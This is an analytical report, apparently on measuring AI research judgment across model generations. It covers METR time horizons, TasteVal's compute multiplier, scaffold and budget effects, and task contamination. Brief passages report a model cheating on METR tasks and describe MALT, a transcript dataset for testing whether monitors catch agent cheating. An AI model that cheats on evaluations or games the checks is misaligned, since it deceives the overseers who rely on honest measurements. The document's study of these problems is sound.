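METR uses tasks of very different lengths and measures difficulty by the time a person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The current suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person one second and the longest more than 20 hours, so weak models can pass some of them and strong models can fail some. METR sets each task's length from the geometric mean of the times of successful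 human attempts, or from an expert's estimate when it has no successful attempts.

METR then fits a curve to each model's passes and failures. The chance of passing a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50 percent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model should pass 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks. METR fits each model separately, so adding a new one doesn't change the old horizons.

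Estimating h requires failures as well as successes. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 left few failures, passing more than 80 percent of the suite, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a post by a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, but the newsletter Understanding AI noted that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

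At this point even the choice of curve matters. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better. In the original results, a few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, so it crossed 50 percent at a longer task length, where there are too few tasks to correct it.

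Individual tasks also have a large influence. When Barry left out the public tasks, about 15 percent of the suite, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40 percent to just over 7 hours. Nearly all of the drop came from losing a handful of RE-Bench's research-engineering tasks on which the model had scored highly, legitimately in Barry's view. The human times are also noisy, and the longest ones are probably overestimates. Barry's rough correction would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by another 25 to 40 percent, though he warns against relying on the exact figures.

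Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, reached the end of the scale. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an online overview, gives the model's horizon as at least 16 hours and reports that METR considered this about the most it could measure until it added tasks. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours, and none takes more than 30. Those five tasks would have to distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 100-hour one, so the interval is very wide and the estimate should be read as a lower bound.

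METR added Mythos Preview to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on 8 May 2026, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. That was still the latest entry in the page's log in mid-August. The log listed only three of the eleven models behind TasteVal's three-month doubling time (GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4). METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 if METR dropped those runs, and more than 270 if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

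By mid-November, METR had not announced a replacement suite in *Notes*, its running list of research updates. In early December, METR's website still featured the time-horizon page, along with a report whose headline describes abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

### Adding harder tasks

The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks, which METR had already tried. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released on 29 January, raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR said at the time that few of the tasks were beyond the latest models, and in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) it called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". In April, METR reported early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark of much longer coding tasks. Agents could already complete some that would take a person weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program.

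Longer tasks are also expensive because people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks. The work could take so long that models saturate the tasks before the tasks are ready. TasteVal's expert runs cost less in total, but still came to about $219,000 for only eight tasks.

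New tasks can also change what a score means. If most of the long tasks added to a suite involve optimization, models that are good at optimization will score higher. METR can check for this by running older models on the new suite, and it has done so for models as far back as GPT-4. Each older model then has a horizon from each suite, and a large difference between the two would show that the scale had shifted. This check only works while companies keep the old models available.

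### Scores without a fixed top

TasteVal gives each task a continuous score instead of a pass mark, with plenty of room above the experts' scores. For most tasks, the limit is theoretical. For example, a language model's loss can't fall below the irreducible loss, which is the unpredictability of the text itself.

This raises the ceiling a lot but doesn't remove it. As an invented example, suppose the naive solution has a loss of 4.0, the expert reaches 3.5 and the irreducible loss is 3.1. The performance multiplier can then never exceed 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Models' scores would probably bunch together well below that, because each further reduction in loss is harder to get than the last.

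The compute multiplier reaches its limit sooner if the experts are the only reference. Because it compares two runs at the lower of their final scores, a model that passes the expert's final score after 10 hours gets 4x, whatever it achieves in the remaining 30 hours. At the low end, every run that finishes below the expert's first submission on a task gets the same multiplier, no matter how far below it finishes.

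Other scales that depend on human performance have the same problem. METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) proposes comparing people and agents by the budget at which their performance curves cross, above which people are the better value. METR's example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. The method works only if the curves cross. On the four TasteVal tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against cost, Opus 5.5 did better than the experts for less money throughout the range they observed, so they had no crossing point to report.

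### Linking scales through shared models

Jaffe and Sherburn compare each model with a reference near its own level, then convert the result into expert units. The references are GPT-4, the human experts and Opus 5.0.

*Tracking the Research Judgment of AI Agents Across Model Generations* first draws a curve for each reference on each task, showing the least compute that any of that reference's runs needed to reach a given score. It then pairs each model with the reference closest to it in release date, for example GPT-4o with GPT-4 and Fable 5.1 with Opus 5.0. The experts have no release date, so the paper gives them Opus 4.8's.

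To convert between neighboring references, Jaffe and Sherburn use bridging models, which both references can measure. A bridging model's average multiplier against each reference must be between 0.05 and 3.0. They estimate how much more efficient the newer reference is by dividing the bridging model's multiplier against the older reference by its multiplier against the newer one.

The numbers in this example are invented and cover a single task:

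| Bridging model | Against older reference | Against newer reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 (GPT-4) | 0.06 (experts) | 10 |
| B | 2.8 (GPT-4) | 0.07 (experts) | 40 |
| C | 0.9 (experts) | 0.6 (Opus 5.0) | 1.5 |

Models A and B give different estimates of the experts' lead over GPT-4, one 10 times and the other 40 times. The geometric mean is √(10 × 40), or 20, so an early model that scores 0.4 against GPT-4 scores 0.4/20, or 0.02, in expert units. Model C gives an estimate of 1.5 times the experts' efficiency for Opus 5.0, so a new model that scores 2.0 against Opus 5.0 scores 2.0 × 1.5, or 3.0, in expert units. On the real benchmark, Jaffe and Sherburn do this for every task and then take the geometric mean of the converted results.

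The method assumes that the ratio between two references is the same at every score, because each bridging model measures it only at the score where that model finishes. This assumption could easily be wrong. Suppose the experts reach a score of 0.3 in 1 hour and 0.5 in 2 hours, while GPT-4 takes 5 hours and 40 hours to reach the same scores. The experts are then 5 times as efficient as GPT-4 at the lower score and 20 times as efficient at the higher one. A weak model that finishes at 0.3 after 40 hours is 5/40, or 0.125, times as efficient as GPT-4. If the bridging models all finished near 0.5, the conversion would divide this by 20 and give 0.006 relative to the experts. Comparing the model with the experts directly gives 1/40, or 0.025, which is four times as high.

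The assumption is probably weakest at the bottom of the scale. The older models' curves flatten early, so the experts' advantage over them would grow as the score rises.

The ratio between the same two references also varies up to ninefold across tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore estimate it separately for each task, which is more accurate than using one pooled ratio but makes each estimate depend on a few models with six runs each. Their confidence intervals include the uncertainty in these ratios but not in the reference curves or the choice of bridging models, which the resampling holds fixed.

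The doubling time since December 2025 hardly changes without the chain, but this is a fairly easy test because the models in that period score fairly close to the experts. The conversion matters more for the earlier models, and Jaffe and Sherburn report no similar check on the 14-month doubling time, which depends on those models. The scale also still has a floor. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, both score 0.01, and there is no reference weaker than GPT-4 to separate them.

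When models far outperform Opus 5.0, evaluators can extend the top of the scale by adding a stronger reference. Earlier scores don't change, provided that some models can be measured against both references. However, errors multiply with each added reference. If three ratios were each 1.5 times too high, the final score would be about 3.4 times too high. A new reference also can't help once models reach the irreducible loss on the tasks, because they then differ only in how quickly they got there.

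### Item response theory and what each scale gives up

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, places models and tasks on one scale by estimating both together. In a common version, the chance that a model passes a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a, the discrimination, is how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. METR's curve has the same form, with log h in place of ability and log t in place of difficulty. But METR fixes each difficulty in advance from human time and fits a slope for each model, whereas item response theory infers difficulty from the models' own results and gives the slope to the task.

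Item response theory helps with tasks that are quick for people but hard for models, because it would rate them as difficult. METR's fit treats them as easy, and the resulting failures flatten the curve. Barry lists both changes, separate difficulties for models and separate slopes for tasks, among those he had not yet tried. Item response theory also handles missing results well. GPT-4 and Opus 5.5 could take mostly different tasks, as long as enough other models had taken some tasks from each set.

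The main drawback is that scores lose their unit. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so an ability of 7 means nothing by itself. A forecaster who needs to know how much experimental compute a model saves can't read that from θ. Jaffe and Sherburn reject the method for this reason and because, in its standard form, each new batch of results changes every model's earlier score. Evaluators can prevent these changes by holding the old difficulties fixed, but any errors in those difficulties then become permanent. The method also doesn't remove the ceiling, because the best-fitting ability for a model that passes every task is infinite.

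Time horizons use a unit anyone can understand, and old results don't change, but they discard too much information about research judgment. RE-Bench tasks have continuous scores, which METR converts to pass or fail. On one task, training a small chatbot, Opus 4.5 passed none of its attempts and Opus 4.6 passed all of them. The pass rates don't show how close Opus 4.5 came to the threshold or how far Opus 4.6 exceeded it. Jaffe and Sherburn add that horizons don't record how much compute a model used, and that they require human times along the whole scale, whereas TasteVal needs only one expert baseline per task. Human time may also be the wrong measure of difficulty. The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* expresses doubt that every kind of difficulty, such as the difficulty of discovering the laws of electromagnetism, can sensibly be measured in time.

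TasteVal's scale uses the compute unit at every level, but the unit's meaning is less literal away from the expert level. A score of 3.0 obtained through Opus 5.0 is an estimate that depends on the constant ratio, not an observation that experts took three times as long to reach the same result.

A broader objection to all three scales is that AI research has no unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same change in temperature, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*. On TasteVal, going from 0.03 to 0.06 and going from 1 to 2 both halve the compute needed, but they may not be equal gains in judgment. The claim that judgment has accelerated depends on accepting compute as the unit.

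## How much of a measured gain comes from the scaffold or the budget?

To separate the effect of a new model from scaffold drift, an evaluator needs to score both the old and new models in each of the old and new scaffolds. The four scores show what each change does alone and how much of the gain appears only when both changes are made together, which statisticians call the interaction.

### A worked example from CORE-Bench

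In CORE-Bench Hard, an agent gets the code, data and README file for a published paper. It has to install the software, run the analysis and answer questions about the results. The 45 tasks mostly test execution, but the same arithmetic applies to tests of judgment.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project, ran the benchmark in a standard scaffold called CORE-Agent so that it could compare models directly. In November 2025, Anthropic's new Opus 4.5 scored lower there than the older Opus 4.1. Nicholas Carlini then told the team that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. The team confirmed this after three days of checks, according to Kapoor's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025). The scores on HAL's leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, convert to these numbers of solved tasks:

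| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 23 of 45 (51%) | 19 of 45 (42%) |
| Opus 4.5 | 19 of 45 (42%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |

From Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent to Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the gain is 12 tasks. It splits like this:

total gain = model alone + scaffold alone + interaction

35 − 23 = (19 − 23) + (19 − 23) + (35 − 19 − 19 + 23)

12 = −4 − 4 + 20

Switching the scaffold to Claude Code led Opus 4.5 to solve 16 more tasks and Opus 4.1 to solve 4 fewer. The interaction between model and scaffold is the difference between those effects, 16 − (−4) = 20 tasks.

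An evaluator who used CORE-Agent throughout would have reported a loss of 4 tasks from one generation to the next, while one who used Claude Code throughout would have reported a gain of 16. Neither the new model nor the new scaffold helped without the other. Dividing the interaction equally would hide this by crediting 6 tasks to the model and 6 to the scaffold.

Each of these scores comes from a single run. A difference of 4 tasks in 45 could easily be chance, but the interaction is about three times its standard error if the four runs are treated as independent. Extra spending doesn't explain the interaction either, since Opus 4.5 cost less to run in Claude Code ($87) than in CORE-Agent ($169).

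Kapoor suggests two possible causes. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Neither explains every case, because Sonnet 4, which came out before Opus 4.1, also did better in Claude Code, scoring 47 percent compared with 33 percent in CORE-Agent.

The grading changed as well. The team found that its scoring script had wrongly failed eight of Opus 4.5's answers, and that a dead link had made a ninth task impossible. Fixing these problems raised the model's score in Claude Code from 78 to 95 percent. That is 44 points above Opus 4.1's original 51 percent, but 17 or 18 of those points came from a correction that only the newer model had received. Kapoor notes that such errors had been hard to spot when the best agents solved about 20 percent of the tasks.

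### The same benchmark with corrected tasks

The size of the gap later changed. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors in 15 of the tasks and exploitable shortcuts in 20. They repaired or removed these tasks and added new ones, for a total of 39. They then ran three models in CORE-Agent, in the open-source scaffold OpenCode and in each model developer's own scaffold (Claude Code for Anthropic, Codex CLI for OpenAI).

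| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent on the original tasks, but only 8 points higher on the corrected ones. Part of the original gap may therefore have come from faulty tasks or grading, although reasoning settings also differed between some of these runs. Opus 4.6 got a perfect score with CORE-Agent, so the scaffold hadn't simply become outdated, although GPT-5.4 scored little more than half as high with it as in Codex CLI.

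The measured gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was 18 points in CORE-Agent, 3 points (one task out of 39) in Claude Code, and zero in OpenCode. A series tracking these generations would therefore have shown a clear advance in CORE-Agent and none in OpenCode.

Such an interaction can arise when one model works around a defect in the scaffold and another doesn't. The logs show that on one task, CORE-Agent's file links pointed to a folder that didn't exist, so the input folder looked empty. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from the wrong experimental condition. Opus 4.6 found the same kind of broken links in the same scaffold, recreated them and got the right answer.

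Scaffolds also affected decisions that look like judgment. When the original code didn't run, agents could diagnose the fault and fix it, or abandon the code and write their own. Fixing succeeded 95 percent of the time and rewriting 68 percent, and the gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both. Agents chose direct fixes 82 percent of the time in Codex CLI and 49 percent in CORE-Agent, so a score for this decision partly reflects the scaffold.

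Equal average scores can hide scaffold effects. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1 percent with both the CORE-Agent and OpenCode scaffolds, but its results differed between them on 12 of the 39 tasks. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that model and scaffold effects can't be cleanly separated.

### One scaffold for every model, or the best one for each?

Freezing the scaffold removes drift, but it can hold back a newer model, as CORE-Agent did with Opus 4.5. A frozen scaffold can also be too difficult for older models to use. Jaffe and Sherburn found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B couldn't reliably use tools over long TasteVal runs, so they gave these models a simpler scaffold. It supplies the task and the history of experiments at every turn and requires only a description of the next experiment.

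In preliminary tests, o1 and o3 performed equally well in the simple and standard scaffolds, though Jaffe and Sherburn give no figures. This is some reassurance, but both models could already manage the standard scaffold. The tests can't show how GPT-4 would have done in the standard scaffold, and the choice of scaffold matters most for models like GPT-4.

The switch in scaffolds can't affect the three-month doubling time since December 2025, because every model behind that figure used the standard scaffold. It could affect the earlier 14-month doubling time, which is based on six models including GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If those two would have scored lower in the standard scaffold, using it for all six models would have made the early trend steeper and the later acceleration smaller.

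The alternative is to give each model the scaffold that suits it best. This makes sense for a forecaster who wants to know what a company can do with its latest agent, since the company will use the model and scaffold together. It may also be the only fair choice if developers train models to work in their own scaffolds. The HAL team had assumed that models and scaffolds were loosely coupled, but began considering model-specific scaffolds after the Opus 4.5 result.

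Testing a model together with its scaffold is a poor way to measure whether the model's own judgment has improved, because the scaffold can supply some of the judgment. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, had Opus 4.8 rewrite parts of the Claude Code scaffold over four rounds, based on how the model LongCat-2.0 worked on three optimization tasks. The rewritten scaffold prompts the agent after every five saved changes to check whether progress has stalled and, if so, to try a larger change. It also protects the best result so far from later mistakes.

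On one task, the agent stopped refining its Python code and switched to C just after this prompt, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average scores rose by 0.12 on the three original tasks and by 0.06 on others of the same type. GPT-5.5 gained 0.03 from the same scaffold, but there was no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task. If a newer model had come with this scaffold, a series tracking model generations would have shown the gain as an improvement in the model's own judgment about when to change course.

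Uneven effort is another problem with choosing the best scaffold for each model. Starace (2026) points out in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study and did less tuning for the others.

A scaffold may change while keeping its name. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eight coding scaffolds in April and July 2026. By July, Codex CLI's developers had copied Claude Code's vocabulary for hooks, which run extra steps at set points in the agent's work. Across the scaffolds, rules about the agent's behavior had also moved from written prompts into configuration settings. An evaluator who reports only "Codex CLI" doesn't specify which version the model used.

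### How much other comparisons depend on the scaffold

*Beyond Final Scores* found much smaller scaffold effects than CORE-Bench. Li and colleagues ran seven models in Claude Code on 36 long research and optimization tasks, three times each (756 runs). They then repeated the test for three of the models in OpenCode and in each developer's own scaffold. On the scoring scale, 0 is the starting solution and 1 is the best possible result, with an expert's solution as another reference point.

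The best score from three attempts differed by at most 0.035 between scaffolds. Average scores varied somewhat more. Compared with Claude Code, the developers' own scaffolds raised the average by 0.019 for GPT-5.5 and by 0.055 for Moonshot's Kimi-K2.7-Code. Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi ranked in the same order in every scaffold, so Li and colleagues conclude that scaffolds mainly affect how consistent a model is.

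That conclusion is safer for these three models than for all seven. In the main comparison, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.663, about 0.018 behind GLM-5.2, which Li and colleagues tested only in Claude Code. The 0.019 that GPT-5.5 gained in its own scaffold would have closed that gap. A small scaffold effect can therefore change the order of models with close scores, even if it leaves the order of widely separated models unchanged.

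Two smaller checks also found stable results. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam* (2026), a benchmark of 29 open-ended machine-learning tasks, runs every model in a scaffold called Terminus 2. In a check on five tasks over 12 hours, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked in the same order in Terminus 2, Claude Code and Codex. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex on three tasks and found overall performance and bottlenecks similar to those in its own scaffold. But the model and scaffold changed together, so their effects could have canceled out.

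Starace's controlled study suggests the opposite. It tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. One scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Another had the model write a plan before using any tools, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. Starace published the hypotheses and design before collecting data, and ran each question three times for every combination of model and scaffold.

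On the harder questions, Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds. That gap excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. GPT-5.5's gap on the same questions was 6 points. The strongest Anthropic model gained the most from the structured scaffolds on these questions, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. The size of the scaffold effect differed significantly between models, the same kind of interaction as on CORE-Bench.

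The 28 points may not apply directly to research agents, for two reasons. Starace turned off the models' extended reasoning, and a more elaborate scaffold may partly make up for its absence. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, including a web browser instead of a search tool, so the large gap between ReAct and the others for Opus 4.7 may be partly an effect of the tools.

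Differences in how similar the scaffolds were may explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Li and colleagues compared mature coding products that do many of the same things, while Starace deliberately compared different structures. If so, a minor update to a scaffold would pose less risk to a series than a change of design, though there is too little evidence to say how large an update is safe.

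TasteVal provides the most direct check for research judgment. To find out whether splitting the work between a Researcher and a Coder lowers scores, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do all eight tasks alone in Claude Code, six times each. It scored 0.80x alone and 0.84x in the split design. The split score was therefore 1.05 times the solo score, with a 95 percent interval from 0.69 to 1.67.

The test shows no sign that the split held the model back, but the interval includes substantial effects in either direction. Working alone, the model did about three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often, and it was slightly more likely to chase chance improvements on the validation set. The test also covers only one model. If the split had halved GPT-5's score and left Opus 4.8's unchanged, the measured trend would be too steep, and this test wouldn't have revealed it.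 Repeating the test with an older model would complete the two-by-two comparison of older and newer models with and without the split.

### When a better scaffold is a larger budget

Some scaffolds do better partly because they let the model spend more. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to reproduce the results of 48 social-science papers by writing their own analysis from the data and a description of the methods, without the original code. The agents sometimes had to guess at details that a paper had left out. One agent used the wrong value for Democrats because the paper hadn't explained how the dataset recorded party.

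GPT-5.4 did best in OpenCode, where 91 percent of its regression coefficients had the same sign as the original. In mini-SWE-agent, another open scaffold with a very simple design, the figure was 78 percent. Guessing "positive" every time would have given 68 percent. Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold, fell between OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, so the developer's scaffold isn't always the best one for a model.

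But GPT-5.4 in OpenCode also made more than twice as many tool calls as any other combination, used many more tokens and took longer. Kohler and colleagues think this extra effort partly explains its lead. Their comparison can't show whether OpenCode helped the model work better or just kept it working longer.

Giving every scaffold the same token limit can be unfair to one that uses more tokens for the same work. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) raises this concern about its own test, which allowed 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5 in every scaffold. To investigate, METR plotted each agent's score at successive token limits, counting any unfinished run as a failure. The slope of the curve at the final limit suggests how much a larger budget would have helped.

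Reasoning effort is another budget, and it affects TasteVal scores considerably. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Opus 5.0 at three effort settings. They also tried a scaffold in which the model must write 200,000 tokens before it can wait idly for an experiment.

| Opus 5.0 setting | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Low effort | 0.58 |
| Medium effort | 0.97 |
| Maximum effort | 1.29 |
| Maximum effort, forced to think more | 2.11 |

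The gain from the last step, adding forced thinking to maximum effort, is smaller than it looks. On the six tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn used to compare all the settings, forced thinking made the model 1.38 times as efficient as maximum effort alone, with an interval from 0.86 to 2.18. They equate this gain with 1.4 months of progress along the recent trend. Forced thinking also raised the total cost by 53 percent.

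The difference between low and maximum effort is 2.2-fold, equivalent to about three and a half months of progress at the same rate. At low effort, Opus 5.0 scored below the 0.84 that its predecessor, Opus 4.8, reached at maximum effort. An evaluator who compared the two models at those settings would have concluded that judgment had declined.

TasteVal mostly avoids this by using each model's highest available setting, but that setting also changes between generations. Opus 4.5 had a thinking budget of 24,000 tokens, while later Opus models ran at a setting called "max". Some of the measured progress may therefore come from more thinking per experiment. Whether to count this as better judgment depends on the purpose. A laboratory with few processors and plenty of money for tokens would benefit from the extra thinking either way, but someone comparing decision quality at equal cost would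 need to remove its effect.

Forced thinking also changed how the model worked. Opus 5.0 often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing results and listed conditions for stopping an experiment. It canceled 3.4 experiments per run, up from 1.25 at ordinary maximum effort and closer to the human experts' 5.4. The way evaluators run the models may therefore partly explain why the models abandon fewer experiments than human experts do.

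### Rankings that change with the time limit

*AutoResearchExam* gives agents 24 hours and measures how early they find good solutions as well as how good those solutions are. Its main score, the area under the AutoResearch curve (AUARC), is an average over time:

AUARC = (r₁Δt₁ + r₂Δt₂ + … + rₙΔtₙ) / T

Here r is the reward on hidden test data for the agent's selected solution during an interval, Δt is the length of that interval, and T is the total time. Agents never see the hidden results.

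OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often started with a strong solution and had the higher reward for about the first three hours, after which Anthropic's Fable 5.1 overtook it. Fable 5.1's lead in AUARC was still narrow at hour 22, because AUARC averages reward over time and so includes the early hours. For example, if one agent had a reward of 0.50 for all 24 hours and another had 0.30 for the first four hours and 0.54 for the other twenty, the second would have the better solution from hour four onwards. Its average would only catch up at hour 24, since (0.30 × 4 + 0.54 × 20) / 24 = 0.50.

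The time limit and the scoring rule can each decide which model ranks first. This is consistent with Jaffe and Sherburn's finding that the overall order on TasteVal barely changed with shorter budgets, because a rank correlation over many models can stay high while two close leaders swap places.

Information in the prompt can also replace part of a time budget. Bespoke Labs condensed lessons from earlier runs into a one-sentence hint and gave it to agents limited to 200 turns. On 22 tasks, the hint raised Opus 5's average reward from 0.441 to 0.547, while a full run without it reached 0.592. The hint therefore provided about 70 percent of the improvement that came from the longer run. If an evaluator adds such advice to a scaffold between generations, the newer model starts with lessons that the older one had to discover for itself.

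### What evaluators should report

Kapoor argues that companies should disclose the scaffold whenever they publish a score. The evidence supports a stricter rule for comparisons across generations. When the scaffold, effort setting or budget changes during a series, evaluators should run at least one model from each side of the change under both conditions and publish all four scores. They should report the model's gain as a range. For the original CORE-Bench, this would be −4 to +16 tasks instead of a single figure of +12. If the range includes zero, as it does there, evaluators can't conclude from the series that the model itself improved.

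If an old model can't use the new scaffold, evaluators can test intermediate models in both the old and new scaffolds, as Jaffe and Sherburn did with o1 and o3, but they should publish the scores and their uncertainty. They should also report the scaffold's version, the reasoning setting, the tokens and money spent, and the results at several time limits. They shouldn't rank models based on differences smaller than those between scaffolds.

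These checks cost much less than building a new benchmark. At Opus 5.5's average cost per run, six runs on each of TasteVal's eight tasks would cost about $13,500, roughly a sixteenth of what the human experts' runs cost. Nobody would have to repeat the experts' runs, because their results would still serve as the baseline.

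## What happens when the same research tasks are used again?

The easiest way to extend a fixed-task series is to give each new model the same tasks as earlier models. But solutions, discussions and records of old attempts accumulate online, so newer models have had more chances to learn about a task than earlier models did. This biases the scores in favor of newer models in a way that looks the same as progress.

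TasteVal's published trend should be largely free of this bias because its tasks were new and private. The risk grows once Jaffe and Sherburn give the same tasks to the next models.

### Routes from an old task to a new model

The simplest way for a reused task to leak is through a published solution that ends up in training data. METR's time-horizon suite draws heavily on HCAST, a set of software and research tasks with four privacy levels. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* explains that these range from tasks only METR has seen to tasks whose public solutions are easy to memorize. About 34 percent of HCAST tasks have public solutions, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, though it is unclear how many of those METR used in its original suite. According to a reply posted under the *Notes*, RE-Bench falls between these extremes, with public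 problems but no public solutions.

An experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) shows how much training on the answers can help with ordinary test questions. The researchers added three copies of six math and science benchmarks to a small model's training data. It averaged 53.3 percent on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5 percent for the same model trained on a similar amount of clean data. The score rose from 21.7 to 40.0 percent on one set of contest problems but didn't change on another.

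An agent with web access can also find a solution during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with medical exam questions. They distinguish pages that only identify the benchmark, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that also give the answer. Answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in one older benchmark were available on the web. Leaks raised scores by up to 4 percent. *Autonomous Research Agents* points out that research tasks built from published papers are especially exposed, because the paper contains the answer. *ResearchGym* therefore blocks 160 web addresses and filters search results by date.

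Developers can also tune a model to a known benchmark without training on its tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the topics of METR's tasks are public and that only 14 tasks were one to four hours long, the range in which the leading models of 2025 scored. A company that trained on similar problems could have raised its model's measured horizon, perhaps without meaning to. The model might have improved at those problems, but the score would overstate its progress on others.

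### Transcripts that show which direction worked

Transcripts of earlier agents' attempts are a less obvious source of contamination. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) is a collection of agent transcripts for testing whether monitoring systems catch cheating. The public part has 7,179 runs by 18 models on 169 tasks, mostly from HCAST and RE-Bench. To avoid contamination, METR released only transcripts of tasks that were already public.

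That precaution protects the private tasks, but transcripts of public tasks still contain information that the tasks themselves don't. Each transcript shows what an agent tried and what happened, often with a final score, and several transcripts of the same task show which approaches worked. It is unknown whether any developer has trained a model on these files.

*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned such records into questions about judgment. It used 1,132 MALT runs on 47 tasks from RE-Bench and HCAST. A language model searched the runs for points where two attempts at the same task took different directions and only one succeeded, or where an agent abandoned one direction and then succeeded with another. After filtering, this produced 112 questions, each with a known better choice.

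In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on similar questions taken from software-engineering runs, not from MALT. Its accuracy rose from 48.6 to 92.9 percent on questions it had trained on. On questions from tasks it had never seen, accuracy rose from 42.7 to 62.4 percent on a roughly comparable measure. A little under half of the gain carried over to new tasks, so an evaluator who reused the old tasks would have overstated the improvement by a factor of about two. Raw transcripts scattered through a huge training set would presumably have a much weaker effect than these labeled questions.

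### Why leaked judgment is hard to recognize

When ordinary test questions leak, investigators can sometimes detect it by matching text word for word. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, by letting them keep writing after they had answered a question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other test questions in order, with their answers. It reproduced 96 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, along with the reference solutions, and in one case copied a spelling mistake. When the researchers marked every reproduced item wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models tested. This correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those items anyway.

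Leaked judgment leaves no such text. Suppose that in the nine-language task, extra passes through the Zulu text stop helping after the second, and a model has read a transcript in which an earlier agent discovered this. The model can propose two passes in its first experiment, give a sensible reason, and save the six hours another researcher would spend comparing mixtures. It doesn't have to remember a number or a line of code to do this. Its compute multiplier goes up, and its experiment description looks like the work of a good researcher.

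Knowing which direction to take can help an agent a lot. Pan and colleagues gave an agent short notes on which choices to make and which to avoid in 41 software tasks. Its success rate rose from 14.6 percent (6 tasks) to 39.0 percent (16 tasks).

The benefit was smaller in *ResearchGym*, where GPT-5 received a description of the core idea behind each paper's winning method, but no code. With this hint, it beat the best of three ordinary runs on only one of five tasks, although it beat their average on three. On one task, the agent understood the idea and wrote a reasonable plan, but the data generator it built never produced any data.

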